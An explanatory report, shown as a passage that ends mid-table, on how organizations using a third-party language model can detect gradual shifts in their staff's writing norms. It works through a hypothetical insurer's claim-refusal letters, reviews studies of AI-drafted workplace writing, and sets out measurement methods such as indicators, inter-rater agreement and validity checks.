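# How downstream deployers can detect value drift introduced by a third-party foundation model

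## What value drift at work is and how a vendor's model could cause it

Many organizations now write with a language model that they neither built nor run. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model, and sells access to it. The organization that uses the model is the deployer. AI can affect a large amount of everyday writing. The 15,000 customer service agents at the American insurer Allstate use AI to write emails to customers about claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they send 50,000 messages a day, and that the AI helps remove insurance jargon and add more empathetic language.

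When nobody specifies the length, tone or structure of a draft, the model uses its defaults, which the vendor sets. Staff who read and send thousands of these drafts may slowly change their views on what a careful reply is, or how much explanation a customer is owed, without anyone in the organization having decided on the change.

### Bate and Lloyd's account

Guy Bate and Rhiannon Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation’s core principles*, define value drift as "a gradual shift in what feels normal, reasonable or acceptable". They say it begins when people fit their work to whatever the technology makes easy and persuasive. Organizations explain themselves in summaries, rationales, emails and feedback forms, and Bate and Lloyd argue that generative AI can change what people accept as a good reason by supplying confident, professional-sounding reasons on demand.

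They give three cases. A manager uses AI to draft performance feedback and avoid a hard conversation. The tone is smoother, but it is harder to find the judgment in the feedback or the person who made it. A policy team generates a balanced justification for a contested decision, and the real trade-offs become less visible. A sole trader uses AI to answer customers in seconds, and over time "responsive" comes to mean an instant generated reply rather than one that somebody has thought about. Only the sole trader's case shows a changed value. In the other two, the texts have changed, but whether anyone's standards have changed depends on what colleagues later come to regard as good feedback or an adequate justification.

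Nobody in these cases breaks a rule, and Bate and Lloyd think the drift happens because the new practice feels helpful. They compare it with social media and privacy, where people still value privacy but many younger users now find normal what once felt intrusive. They recommend that organizations periodically review AI-mediated decisions in areas such as hiring, performance management and customer communication, watch whether the meaning of fairness, accountability or care is changing in practice, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning behind a decision that AI helped to shape.

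This opinion article offers illustrations but no measurements, and it doesn't explain how a reviewer would tell that a meaning had changed. That gap matters because a reviewer who has drifted along with everyone else will find the new letters normal.

### An invented insurer and the model it buys

A hypothetical insurer employs 480 claims staff in 24 teams of 20. They have always written their own letters to customers, and they now start drafting them with a vendor's model. Until now, a good letter refusing part of a water damage claim has named the policy clause, explained in a few sentences how the clause applied to the customer's kitchen, and told the customer how to contest the decision.

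The model comes with defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as "overridable starting points" for cases where neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, asks for succinct, direct writing in a professional tone, with longer answers on complicated topics and shorter ones to simple factual questions (OpenAI, 2025). On legal, medical and financial matters, the model should give information without definitive advice and add a concise disclaimer. These defaults are sensible for a general assistant, but OpenAI did not choose them with a refused water-damage claim in mind. The model may also fail to follow them. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted answers and may repeat the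 same phrases across sessions.

The insurer can change much of this with a system prompt or fine-tuning. A system prompt is standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation, for instance to name the policy clause in every refusal. It changes the model's input but not the model itself. In fine-tuning, the deployer, or the vendor on its behalf, trains the finished model further on chosen examples, such as the insurer's best old letters. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

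The insurer also has to choose which model name its software will use. An alias is a name that the vendor can point at newer versions, while a snapshot is a name meant to stay with one version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the alias "chat-latest" moved to newer versions in June, August and October 2026. A name's format doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Even a snapshot fixes only the model, so Anthropic can still update the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it. Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

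### From a default to a habit

For a vendor's default to become a value at the insurer, five steps have to happen in order: the vendor sets the default, the model drafts accordingly, staff accept the drafts, readers come to expect such texts, and staff begin to write that way unaided. The process can stop at any step, and what the insurer would see depends on where it stops.

**The vendor sets a default.** Vendors tune defaults for their users as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the standard thinking time of a reasoning model in ChatGPT in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, and in May it adjusted another model to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. A claims department might have chosen different defaults. If the chain stopped here, the vendor's default would not affect the insurer's drafts, perhaps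 because a system prompt overrides it or because it matches the house style. Test drafts of the water-damage letter would then be as long and as specific as the old letters.

**The model drafts.** Suppose instead that the drafts give the reason for refusal in one general sentence. If the chain stopped at this point, staff would be rewriting the drafts or throwing them away. The insurer would find that the drafts in its logs differed widely from the letters it mailed, and the mailed letters would still match the baseline (the same features measured before the model came into use). Keeping to the standard this way takes a lot of staff time, and it may not last through a busy month.

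**Staff accept the draft.** *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports 19 interviews in which people watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated AI assistant. They had shifted from recalling ideas to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presented. A claims handler in that position will check whether anything in the draft is wrong, but may never ask what this customer needs to know. Inertia probably contributes too. Amp's *Who Cares About the Model?* reports that 69% of users of a new settings dial never moved it off "medium". If the chain stopped here, the letters would have changed but staff would still hold their old standards. In a blind comparison, team leaders would still prefer the old kind of letter, and staff would call the new ones good enough for the time available.

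**Readers come to expect such texts.** The readers who matter most are the company's own staff, including the team leader who checks letters, the colleague who takes over a file, and the new hire who learns the job from last year's correspondence. Once they expect the one-sentence reason, a workplace norm has started to change. Such a norm is a shared expectation about how to do the work and what colleagues will approve of. *Value-Centric AI*, an editorial in an information systems journal (Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026), describes a general loop in which AI outputs shape expectations and later judgments, which people may then take as evidence for the pattern the system produced. At the insurer, three sentences about one kitchen begin to look slow or amateurish. If the chain stopped here, team leaders would rate the new style higher than they used to, while staff working without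 the model would still write the old kind of letter.

**Staff write that way unaided.** When the system is down, handlers write the one-sentence reason themselves. The insurer can catch this with an unaided sample, a set of letters that staff write without the model. One-sentence reasons in that sample are strong evidence that something in the staff has changed, but they don't show what. Handlers may believe one sentence is enough, be guessing what the team leader likes, or be out of practice. Richter and colleagues call this last possibility capability erosion, in which professionals who routinely let AI draft may stop exercising the judgment they would need to challenge it. Handlers who write thin letters but wish they could write better ones have lost a skill and kept the value, so the insurer needs the readers' verdicts alongside the unaided letters.

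A medical experiment gives good reason not to infer a changed norm from changed output. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes how prescribing fell and diagnostic testing rose when some patients had access to a chatbot before they saw a physician. The researchers attribute the direction of these changes to defensive guardrails that developers had built into the AI. The differences between groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, which suggests that the physicians had not absorbed the new pattern. The researchers limit this finding to the exposure rate they studied. The parallel with office drafting is also loose, because the patients used the AI and the physicians met its effects secondhand. A claims handler who edits model drafts all day has far more exposure.

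### Model change, text change and value drift

People often confuse three different changes, partly because "drift" can refer to any of them. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, for example, uses "value drift" for the way an early version of GPT-3 altered texts it summarized, such as by recasting Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. That drift is in a model's output, whereas Bate and Lloyd use the term for a change in people.

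| What changes | Where it shows | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model: the vendor's product returns different answers | The same tasks, given to the model on two dates | The vendor restores the earlier version |
| The texts: letters differ while staff use the tool | Letters sent before and after adoption | Staff stop using the tool |
| The norm: staff expect and approve of different letters | Readers' judgments, read alongside unaided letters | People change their expectations again |

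Value drift can happen without any change to the model. Suppose the insurer uses a fixed snapshot of the model, which behaves identically for two years. In the first month, handlers rewrite half of every draft because they remember what a letter used to contain. By the second year, they correct only the names and dates, a fifth of them have never written a refusal from scratch, and team leaders have stopped sending back thin explanations. Monitoring the vendor's model over those two years would correctly have shown no change.

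A vendor's model can also change without causing value drift at work. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of 248,400 calls to commercial models between September 2025 and October 2026, found a change behind a model's identifier but could not establish which mechanism had caused it. If a change like this made the insurer's model write longer letters, and handlers trimmed them to the usual length, the norm would have held. A new version could even counteract drift by restoring explanations that the old version left out. Deployers therefore need different tests for the vendor's model and the workplace, and they cannot infer the result of one from the other.

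### Efficiency, brevity and templating

None of these qualities is bad in itself, which is partly why the drift is hard to see. A default that weakens one value may support another, or support the same value in a different letter.

An efficient draft quickly reaches a settled answer. For a family with a flooded kitchen, getting a decision on Tuesday instead of Friday is a form of care, and staff can spend the hours saved on routine letters on difficult ones. The risk is that care comes to be judged by speed. A handler who phones a customer to clear up an odd detail then looks inefficient, when a year earlier the same call looked conscientious. Richter and colleagues note that users may not realize when an AI system puts efficiency ahead of fairness, privacy or teamwork. Staff may not even agree on what efficiency is for. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of user-experience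 designers' workplaces, participants hoped for productivity and new skills, but these hopes conflicted with their wish for autonomy, mastery and lasting professional worth. Bate and Lloyd, in *Managing through the AI mirror*, warn that using generative AI only for efficiency will breed a culture of speed and superficiality, but also suggest that an automatically drafted performance review can prompt a manager to think harder about tone and fairness. On that view, the same draft could weaken or strengthen a manager's judgment, depending on whether the manager stops to question it.

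Brevity can respect the reader, because many customers will not finish a two-page letter, and a short, plain refusal may be the first one they understand. But the easiest things to cut from a refusal are the particulars, the doubts and the route of appeal. If letters regularly omit them, staff may come to see citing a clause as a sufficient reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* addresses this problem by advising developers who want short answers to state which facts, caveats and next steps the model must keep. The same guide describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-6 Astra tends toward detail. So a deployer can't assume that AI will push its letters toward brevity. With a wordier model, the insurer might drift the other way, with staff coming to mistake length for thoroughness and to see a clear half-page letter as careless.

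Templating gives different cases the same structure and phrases. This can support fairness, because two customers with the same damage and policy should get the same explanation, and a fixed structure makes a tired handler less likely to forget to mention the appeal. But fairness also requires noticing when cases differ, and a template makes them look alike. Templating can also weaken care. A sentence of sympathy shows concern when a handler chose to write it for that customer. If it opens every letter, customers may learn to skip it, and staff may come to feel that including it is all the sympathy they need to show.

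## What studies have found about AI drafts and workplace writing

Researchers have studied some of the five steps from a vendor's default to a staff habit much more than others. Several experiments show that models write differently from people, and that people who ask for a draft often keep most of it. There is much less evidence on whether colleagues come to expect such texts, or whether staff write that way without the model. No published study appears to have followed all five steps inside one organization. A deployer can therefore estimate in advance how much its texts may change, but can't estimate the effect on its staff's habits.

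### How model drafts differ from what people write

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 emails written by people and models. The writers played a game in which a human resources officer has to resolve awkward situations by email, such as refusing a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied far more, and some were curt. When a model rewrote a person's email, the result moved toward the models' usual style, and the emails that began furthest from that style changed the most. A deployer that tracks only average tone would miss the accompanying loss of variety among emails.

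Having staff write first and use the model only as an editor may not avoid the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and comments, then compared the models' revisions with the students'. They measured vocabulary change on a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

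Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In a letter refusing an insurance claim, a similar reversal could misstate the company's reason. These are small models, and stronger ones may be better at following an instruction to edit lightly, but the result is a good reason to check edited letters as well as fully drafted ones.

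### How much of a draft people keep

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested what employees do with a draft that doesn't match their own style. Eighty-six Japanese and 89 American full-time employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button for a ready-made draft, then edit it or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses before collecting data. They scored each email by counting indirect or softening phrases, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words.

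| Change from the unaided email, in phrases per 100 words | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese employees | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American employees | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The Japanese employees' unaided emails were more indirect than the Americans'. Each group changed a lot when the draft clashed with its usual style, and hardly at all when the draft matched it.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts influence people more, but a simpler explanation is that people kept most of the draft's wording. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails would have the draft's style whatever the person's own style was. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional softening phrase in a person's unaided email was associated with 0.93 less change. That leaves almost no trace of the person's own style in the final text, although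 one short email is a noisy measure of anyone's style. If this explanation is right, the size of the shift depends mainly on the gap between the AI model's default style and the house style, which a deployer can measure before anyone uses the model.

The shifts are probably larger than they would be in a real office. To give the experiment the best chance of finding an effect, the researchers collected six drafts for each candidate scenario, chose the scenarios with the widest stylistic gap, and used only the two most extreme drafts. Participants never sent the emails, and the researchers analyzed only people who had asked for a draft both times, which left out 36% of the Americans.

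Across the 54 drafts the researchers collected, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.33 softening phrases per 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.27. The gap of almost three phrases between GPT-5.5 and Claude is larger than the average shift in the experiment, which was 2.60 with the indirect draft and 2.09 with the direct one. Switching vendors could therefore noticeably change the tone of a company's letters, even if its staff work as before.

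How people use the model also matters. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 generated little or no text with it, and their essays resembled the ones by people without AI. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. But people chose how much to rely on the model, so this comparison isn't randomized, and someone with no strong opinion might be happier to let it write. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written unaided, so a deployer can't count on staff complaints to reveal a change.

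At work, people seem to be more selective. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba. Agents with access to an AI assistant used its suggestions in only 21.5% of their chats, though they sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents for a business software company. They adopted an average of 38% of the suggestions they received.

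These figures allow a rough forecast. Suppose that 90% of the invented insurer's old refusal letters name the policy clause, but only 40% of the model's drafts do. If handlers start every letter from a draft and leave this feature unchanged 90% of the time, the share of letters that name the clause will fall by 45 percentage points (50 × 0.9), to 45%. If they use drafts for only 21.5% of letters, as at Alibaba, the share will fall by about 10 points, to 80%. Either drop could happen without any change in the handlers' standards.

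Texts can also shift like this outside experiments. The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the wording of petitions followed parallel trends in the two groups of countries, except while only one group had the tool. The tool's text changed again in mid-2024, when the website briefly switched to a different model.

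### What changes in an office over weeks and months

The largest workplace experiment measured how people spent their time, not what they wrote. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. The firms gave a random half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draft emails and documents and summarize meetings. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and using it in at least half of the weeks cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. Regular users still replied to about as many email threads. Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot most in meetings.

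Dillon and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to coordination. A worker can change how she handles her own inbox, but colleagues have to agree on new norms to have shorter or fewer meetings. If so, individual habits may change well before shared expectations do.

However, shared expectations had little chance to change during the experiment, because the median participant had only one close coworker with Copilot. Even among participants with above-median access around them, an average of 37% of close coworkers had it. A new norm could form much more easily at a company that gives a model to whole teams at once. The researchers also could not see what anyone wrote, so the emails could have become vaguer or clearer without affecting the results. Use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, so the average is a poor forecast for any single employer.

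The Alibaba experiment measured outcomes closer to the content of the work. For four weeks in early 2024, Ni and colleagues compared a random half of the agents, who had the assistant, with the rest. Access to the assistant cut the time taken to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of whole chats by 1.1%. It also raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Because many agents used the assistant little, the researchers also estimated the effect of using it in every chat, which was a rise of 0.184 points. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. The researchers point out that the assistant gave agents no new solutions to offer and no more authority. A deployer that tracked only customer ratings could see an improvement while the substance of its decisions stayed the same.

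These averages combine opposite effects. Access raised the ratings of the agents who had started with the lowest ratings by 0.812 points. It lowered the ratings of the best-rated fifth by 0.283 points, and their customers came back slightly more often. The best agents also took longer to reply when they used the assistant, apparently because they spent more time in other chats. This matters for detecting value drift because the best staff's work often sets the standard for everyone else. A deployer that reports one average for all its staff could miss a decline among the best.

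### What readers come to expect

The least studied step is whether staff who read AI-assisted texts for months start to expect them. No experiment seems to have measured this, so the evidence is indirect.

Alibaba's customers sent shorter and simpler messages, more brief confirmations and fewer pictures to agents who used the assistant. Their messages remained shorter late in the chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions. An AI tool can evidently affect the person on the other side of a conversation within minutes. But these customers may simply have had less left to explain, and their idea of good service need not have changed.

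Academic peer review is a closer example of differences in what counts as a sufficient reason. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, from papers with one human review and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Scores were also higher in the AI reviews, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the paper's abstract reports a gap of a full point, which doesn't match these averages. Reading many AI reviews might lead people to care less about clarity, but the study can't show that because it compares human texts with model texts and doesn't follow any reviewer's standards over time.

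In the human resources game, a model, GPT-4o, read each email and decided whether it had solved the problem. It passed 23.5% of people's emails, compared with 48% of those by Qwen 3 and 54% of those by Kimi K2, the best models at the task. Weaker models did about as well as people, at 22% to 28%. The better models' emails were longer, which explains only part of their advantage. Having a model rewrite a person's email often helped. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time on their own and nearly always when they rewrote a person's email.

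If a company scored its staff's letters with a judge like this, handlers would have a reason to write like a model even if they didn't think the result was better. The scores would also depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried ten, and the stronger models preferred subtler, more tactful emails than the weaker ones did. Even the most capable judges agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

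Human colleagues may resist the new style. Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?* reports a June 2026 survey of 921 American workers. Of these, 51% preferred a coworker's own message, even if it was a little messy, while 25% preferred a polished one from an AI. When they could tell that a coworker had used AI, 30% thought the coworker "didn't care enough to write it themselves". Among senior leaders, 43% thought the coworker was being efficient and smart, compared with 24% of staff without management duties. Senior leaders may therefore accept AI-styled writing sooner than the staff whose work they judge.

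In HR Brew's *Beyond workslop*, researchers Jeff Hancock and Kate Niederhoffer, who helped coin the word "workslop" for careless AI-generated work, warn that it makes colleagues mistrust one another. The article contains no measurements of this. If they are right, mistrust could keep colleagues from ever coming to regard AI-styled texts as good, even if staff keep sending them.

### Whether people write differently without the model

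A short period of AI help can change how people write on their own. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, had 968 people offer support to a chatbot that played a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some participants received personalized feedback from an AI coach, but everyone wrote their own replies. Of those with the AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without coaching. The coached participants encouraged the chatbot to say more (up 0.59 standard deviations) and gave less unsolicited advice (down 0.57), but their replies did not become more alike.

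This is evidence that AI can improve how people write without it. It is less clear that drafts would have the same effect, because the coach gave people advice on what to do differently, whereas a draft only gives them a finished text. The experiment also took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

There is some evidence that people absorb opinions from texts they write with AI. *Reactive Writers* cites earlier experiments in which writing with biased models changed the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterward. Opinions differ from standards for judging work, but these experiments make it more plausible that standards could shift in the same way.

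The Alibaba results are less supportive. Agents wrote longer messages with a richer vocabulary early in the chat, when the assistant was making suggestions. Ni and colleagues found no significant difference in the agents' wording later in the same chats, when they no longer had suggestions to use. Four weeks may have been too short for a habit to form, and closing a chat calls for different phrases from diagnosing a problem.

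Studies of general language use have found changes consistent with people picking up AI habits, but they can't establish the cause. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million engineering articles. After 2022, words typical of language models rose 82% above their trend in the abstracts, while control words of the same register did not rise. Qualifying words became rarer and emphatic ones more common. Many researchers may have used AI to write or edit their articles, in which case the figures are weak evidence of how they write without it.

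Unscripted speech is a better test because people usually produce it without AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports that most AI-associated words became more common in unscripted spoken English, while words in a comparison set were about as likely to become less common as more common. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the increase or the language was already changing in that direction.

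People's own reports are weak evidence of whether AI has changed how they write. In Omni Calculator's survey, 30% said they sometimes or often noticed themselves writing or talking in an "AI style" without using AI, and 16% said that because of AI they now structured their messages the same way every time. To answer correctly, people have to remember how they used to write and work out what caused any difference, and the questions are leading. They may blame AI for a habit they always had, such as using bullet points, or not notice that their standards have drifted. Self-reports were also unreliable in the coaching experiment, where Kumar and colleagues found no relation between how empathetic people said they were and how well they expressed empathy in writing.

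### The closest study to the whole chain

The study of 5,172 support agents comes closest to following the chain inside one organization. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average.

Agents relied on the assistant more as the months passed. The most reluctant agents initially followed fewer than 20% of its suggestions, but by the fifth month their rate had risen by more than half. Agents with over a year of experience started out more skeptical than newer colleagues but caught up within five months. Even the most skilled agents followed more suggestions over time, although the quality of their conversations fell slightly. A deployer that checks its staff's use of drafts only in the first month could therefore underestimate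 the eventual effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that less skilled agents started to write more like highly skilled ones. This convergence may differ from the kind that worries Bate and Lloyd. The assistant learned partly from the conversations of the company's own top agents, so it spread a standard the company already had, whereas a company that uses a general model without customizing it gets the vendor's defaults.

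The study's most useful evidence for detecting drift comes from unplanned outages, when agents had to work without the assistant for a few minutes or hours. Agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before getting it. The gain was larger after three months of use than after one, and it appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The agents who improved seem to have learned something lasting. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare and customers may have brought different problems at those times.

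The outage analysis measured how long chats took but not how agents worded them, so it can't show whether agents kept the assistant's style as well as its speed. The researchers also didn't test whether agents or their managers had changed their views of what makes a good reply. A deployer could gather some of this missing evidence by collecting the replies its agents write without the assistant during outages.

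## Choosing indicators and recording a baseline

Before the insurer starts using the model, it needs to decide what to count in its letters and record the current counts. If it waits until staff have used the model for a year, it can compare the new letters only with what staff remember of the old ones.

### From a stated value to something countable

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how social scientists measure abstract concepts such as democracy. They narrow the concept to an explicit definition, choose indicators that follow from it, write instructions for measuring them, and check whether they can trust the results.

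Researchers often don't define the concept they ask a model to measure. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 tasks in which papers in leading journals had used a language model to measure a concept. In 29 of them, the researchers hadn't tried to define it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without saying what "offensive" meant. If the insurer asked a model to score letters for "care" without defining it, the meaning of care would depend on the model, and the insurer is trying to find out whether a model is changing that meaning.

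The insurer starts by naming the value. Its own published values are the obvious source, and an outside list can show what they leave out. Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) built *PROTECT*, a taxonomy of 21 organizational values, by having GPT-4 generate values from general theories of human values, Microsoft's data-governance policies and its own knowledge, then grouping similar definitions. In their survey of managers, 93% affirmed that all the values were important and the list was complete. The list includes accountability, transparency, empathy and diligence, but doesn't name fairness, care or candor. The definitions also lean toward security and relations between colleagues. Empathy matters for "promoting a positive organizational culture and effective collaboration", with no mention of a customer who has suffered a loss. The insurer can use *PROTECT* as a checklist, but should write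 its own definitions.

Next, the deployer looks for the texts and decisions in which the value shows. Care shows in refusal letters and in whether a handler phoned the customer before refusing, though the letter may not mention the call. Routine payment confirmations are a poor place to look because handlers have little discretion over them.

Then team leaders write down what good and bad cases look like. They might pick ten old letters they would gladly send again and ten they would send back, with reasons for each choice. A good refusal names the clause on gradual leaks, explains that the plumber found months of corrosion, and says that a second plumber's report could change the decision. A bad one says only that the policy doesn't cover the damage. Borderline cases are especially useful, such as a warm letter that gives no reason or a curt letter that contains everything the customer needs.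 Handlers and customers should also have a say, since they may disagree with team leaders about what care requires. A model can help by drafting definitions for discussion, but as *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out, it can't determine which one answers the researchers' question.

The indicators should be concrete features of a letter or file. The University of Helsinki's *Poking the LLMs* reports that people rarely agree on which values a text expresses. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 supportive conversations. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.77 out of 1 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience. "Does this letter mention facts from the claim?" is therefore a better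 question for readers than "Does this letter show care?"

The insurer might settle on these eight indicators:

| Value | Meaning in a refused claim | First indicator | Second indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The handler has considered this customer's situation | Case-specific facts per letter, such as the room and the cause of the leak | Share of refusals where the handler first contacted the customer about an unclear detail |
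| Candor | The customer learns the real reason and how firm it is | Share of letters that name a clause and explain how it applies | Share of letters on doubtful claims that say what evidence could change the decision |
| Accountability | A person stands behind the decision | Share of letters that name the person who decided | Share of files in which that person recorded their reasons |
| Fairness | Similar claims get similar treatment, and handlers notice real differences | Share of matched pairs of similar claims with the same outcome | Share of borderline claims referred to a colleague |

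Four of these indicators come from letters and four from claims files. A model could raise all four letter counts without anyone at the insurer behaving differently, so the insurer needs the files as well.

### Checking that readers agree

Two people should apply each definition to the same letters without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree is a misleading score, because two readers who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

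κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two team leaders read 100 refusals and decide whether each explains how the clause applies to the claim.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 45 | 15 |
| First reader: no | 5 | 35 |

The two readers agree on 80 of 100 letters, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first reader says yes to 60% of the letters and the second to 50%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of letters and no to 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

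*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, though many texts set it at 0.80. In 15 of the 20 disagreements in the table, the first reader accepted an explanation that the second did not, so the definition probably doesn't specify how much explanation is enough. The team leaders should discuss those letters, tighten the wording and repeat the test on a new set.

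Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every letter has the feature. Suppose two readers each say yes to 95 of 100 letters, but never say no to the same letter. They agree on 90% of the letters, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 even though 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly. The insurer can avoid this problem by including plenty of bad letters in the set it uses to test a definition, and by reporting both kappa and the percentage agreement.

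Once people agree, a language model may be able to do most of the rating. In the empathy study, the median agreement between experts and a model was 0.60, about the same as the 0.58 among experts, while crowdworkers were less reliable. The insurer would still need to compare the model's ratings with those of its own team leaders on each indicator. It should also have the same version of the model rate old and new letters together, in random order and without dates, because a change in the rating model could otherwise look like a change in the letters.

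### Whether the count stands for the value

Readers can agree perfectly on a count that has little to do with the value it is meant to measure. For example, an insurer's old refusal letter might mention three facts about the claim in 240 words, and its new one might mention the same three in 120. If the insurer measured care by length, it would report that care had halved. If it counted facts per letter, it would report no change, and if it counted facts per 100 words, it would report that care had doubled. Facts per letter is the best of these three measures because the customer needs each fact only once.

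Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Several are easy for the insurer to collect. If the count of facts rises and falls with the word count, it may be measuring little besides length. Letters that team leaders sent back before the rollout should score worse than those they approved. Customers who received letters with few facts should be more likely to phone to ask why their claim failed. If neither expectation holds, the indicator or the definition behind it is probably wrong.

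One such check is rarely enough, but researchers often stop there. Desai and colleagues found that of the 42 tasks where researchers attempted any validation, 28 used only one kind of evidence. Some researchers also had people check very few texts, in one case 50 of 68,000 posts.

### Why rewarding an indicator corrupts it

An indicator can also stop working because people start aiming for it (Goodhart's law). Suppose the insurer pays handlers a bonus for including case-specific facts in their letters. They can earn it by adding the policy number, the date of the call and the customer's street, none of which helps explain the refusal. The count goes up, but the letters may get worse because the useful facts are harder to find.

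Language models make this count easier to inflate. A claims handler has to pad each letter by hand, but one line in a system prompt asking for four facts about the claim can immediately raise the count in every draft. The insurer might have good reason to add that line, but afterward the count would mostly show that the model follows instructions.

The insurer should therefore keep the indicators out of bonuses and appraisals. It should also hold back one or two indicators, so that nobody uses them to write prompts or judge vendors, and have people read a small random sample of letters in full. If the published counts improve but the held-back indicators and the readers' verdicts do not, someone is probably tailoring the letters to the published counts.

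### Measuring brevity and templating

A computer can measure brevity and templating without anyone judging the letters. The simplest measures need only counting, as Sakai and colleagues did with softening phrases. Compare two invented pairs of sentences, each 11 words long. The first pair follows a template:

- We are sorry to hear about the damage to your kitchen.
- We are sorry to hear about the damage to your bathroom.

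The second pair is specific to each claim:

- The pipe under your sink leaked for weeks before it burst.
- Rain came through a window that was open during the storm.

| Measure | Formula | Templated pair | Specific pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per text | 11 | 11 |
| Lexical diversity (type-token ratio) | Different words ÷ all words | 11 ÷ 22 = 0.50 | 21 ÷ 22 = 0.95 |
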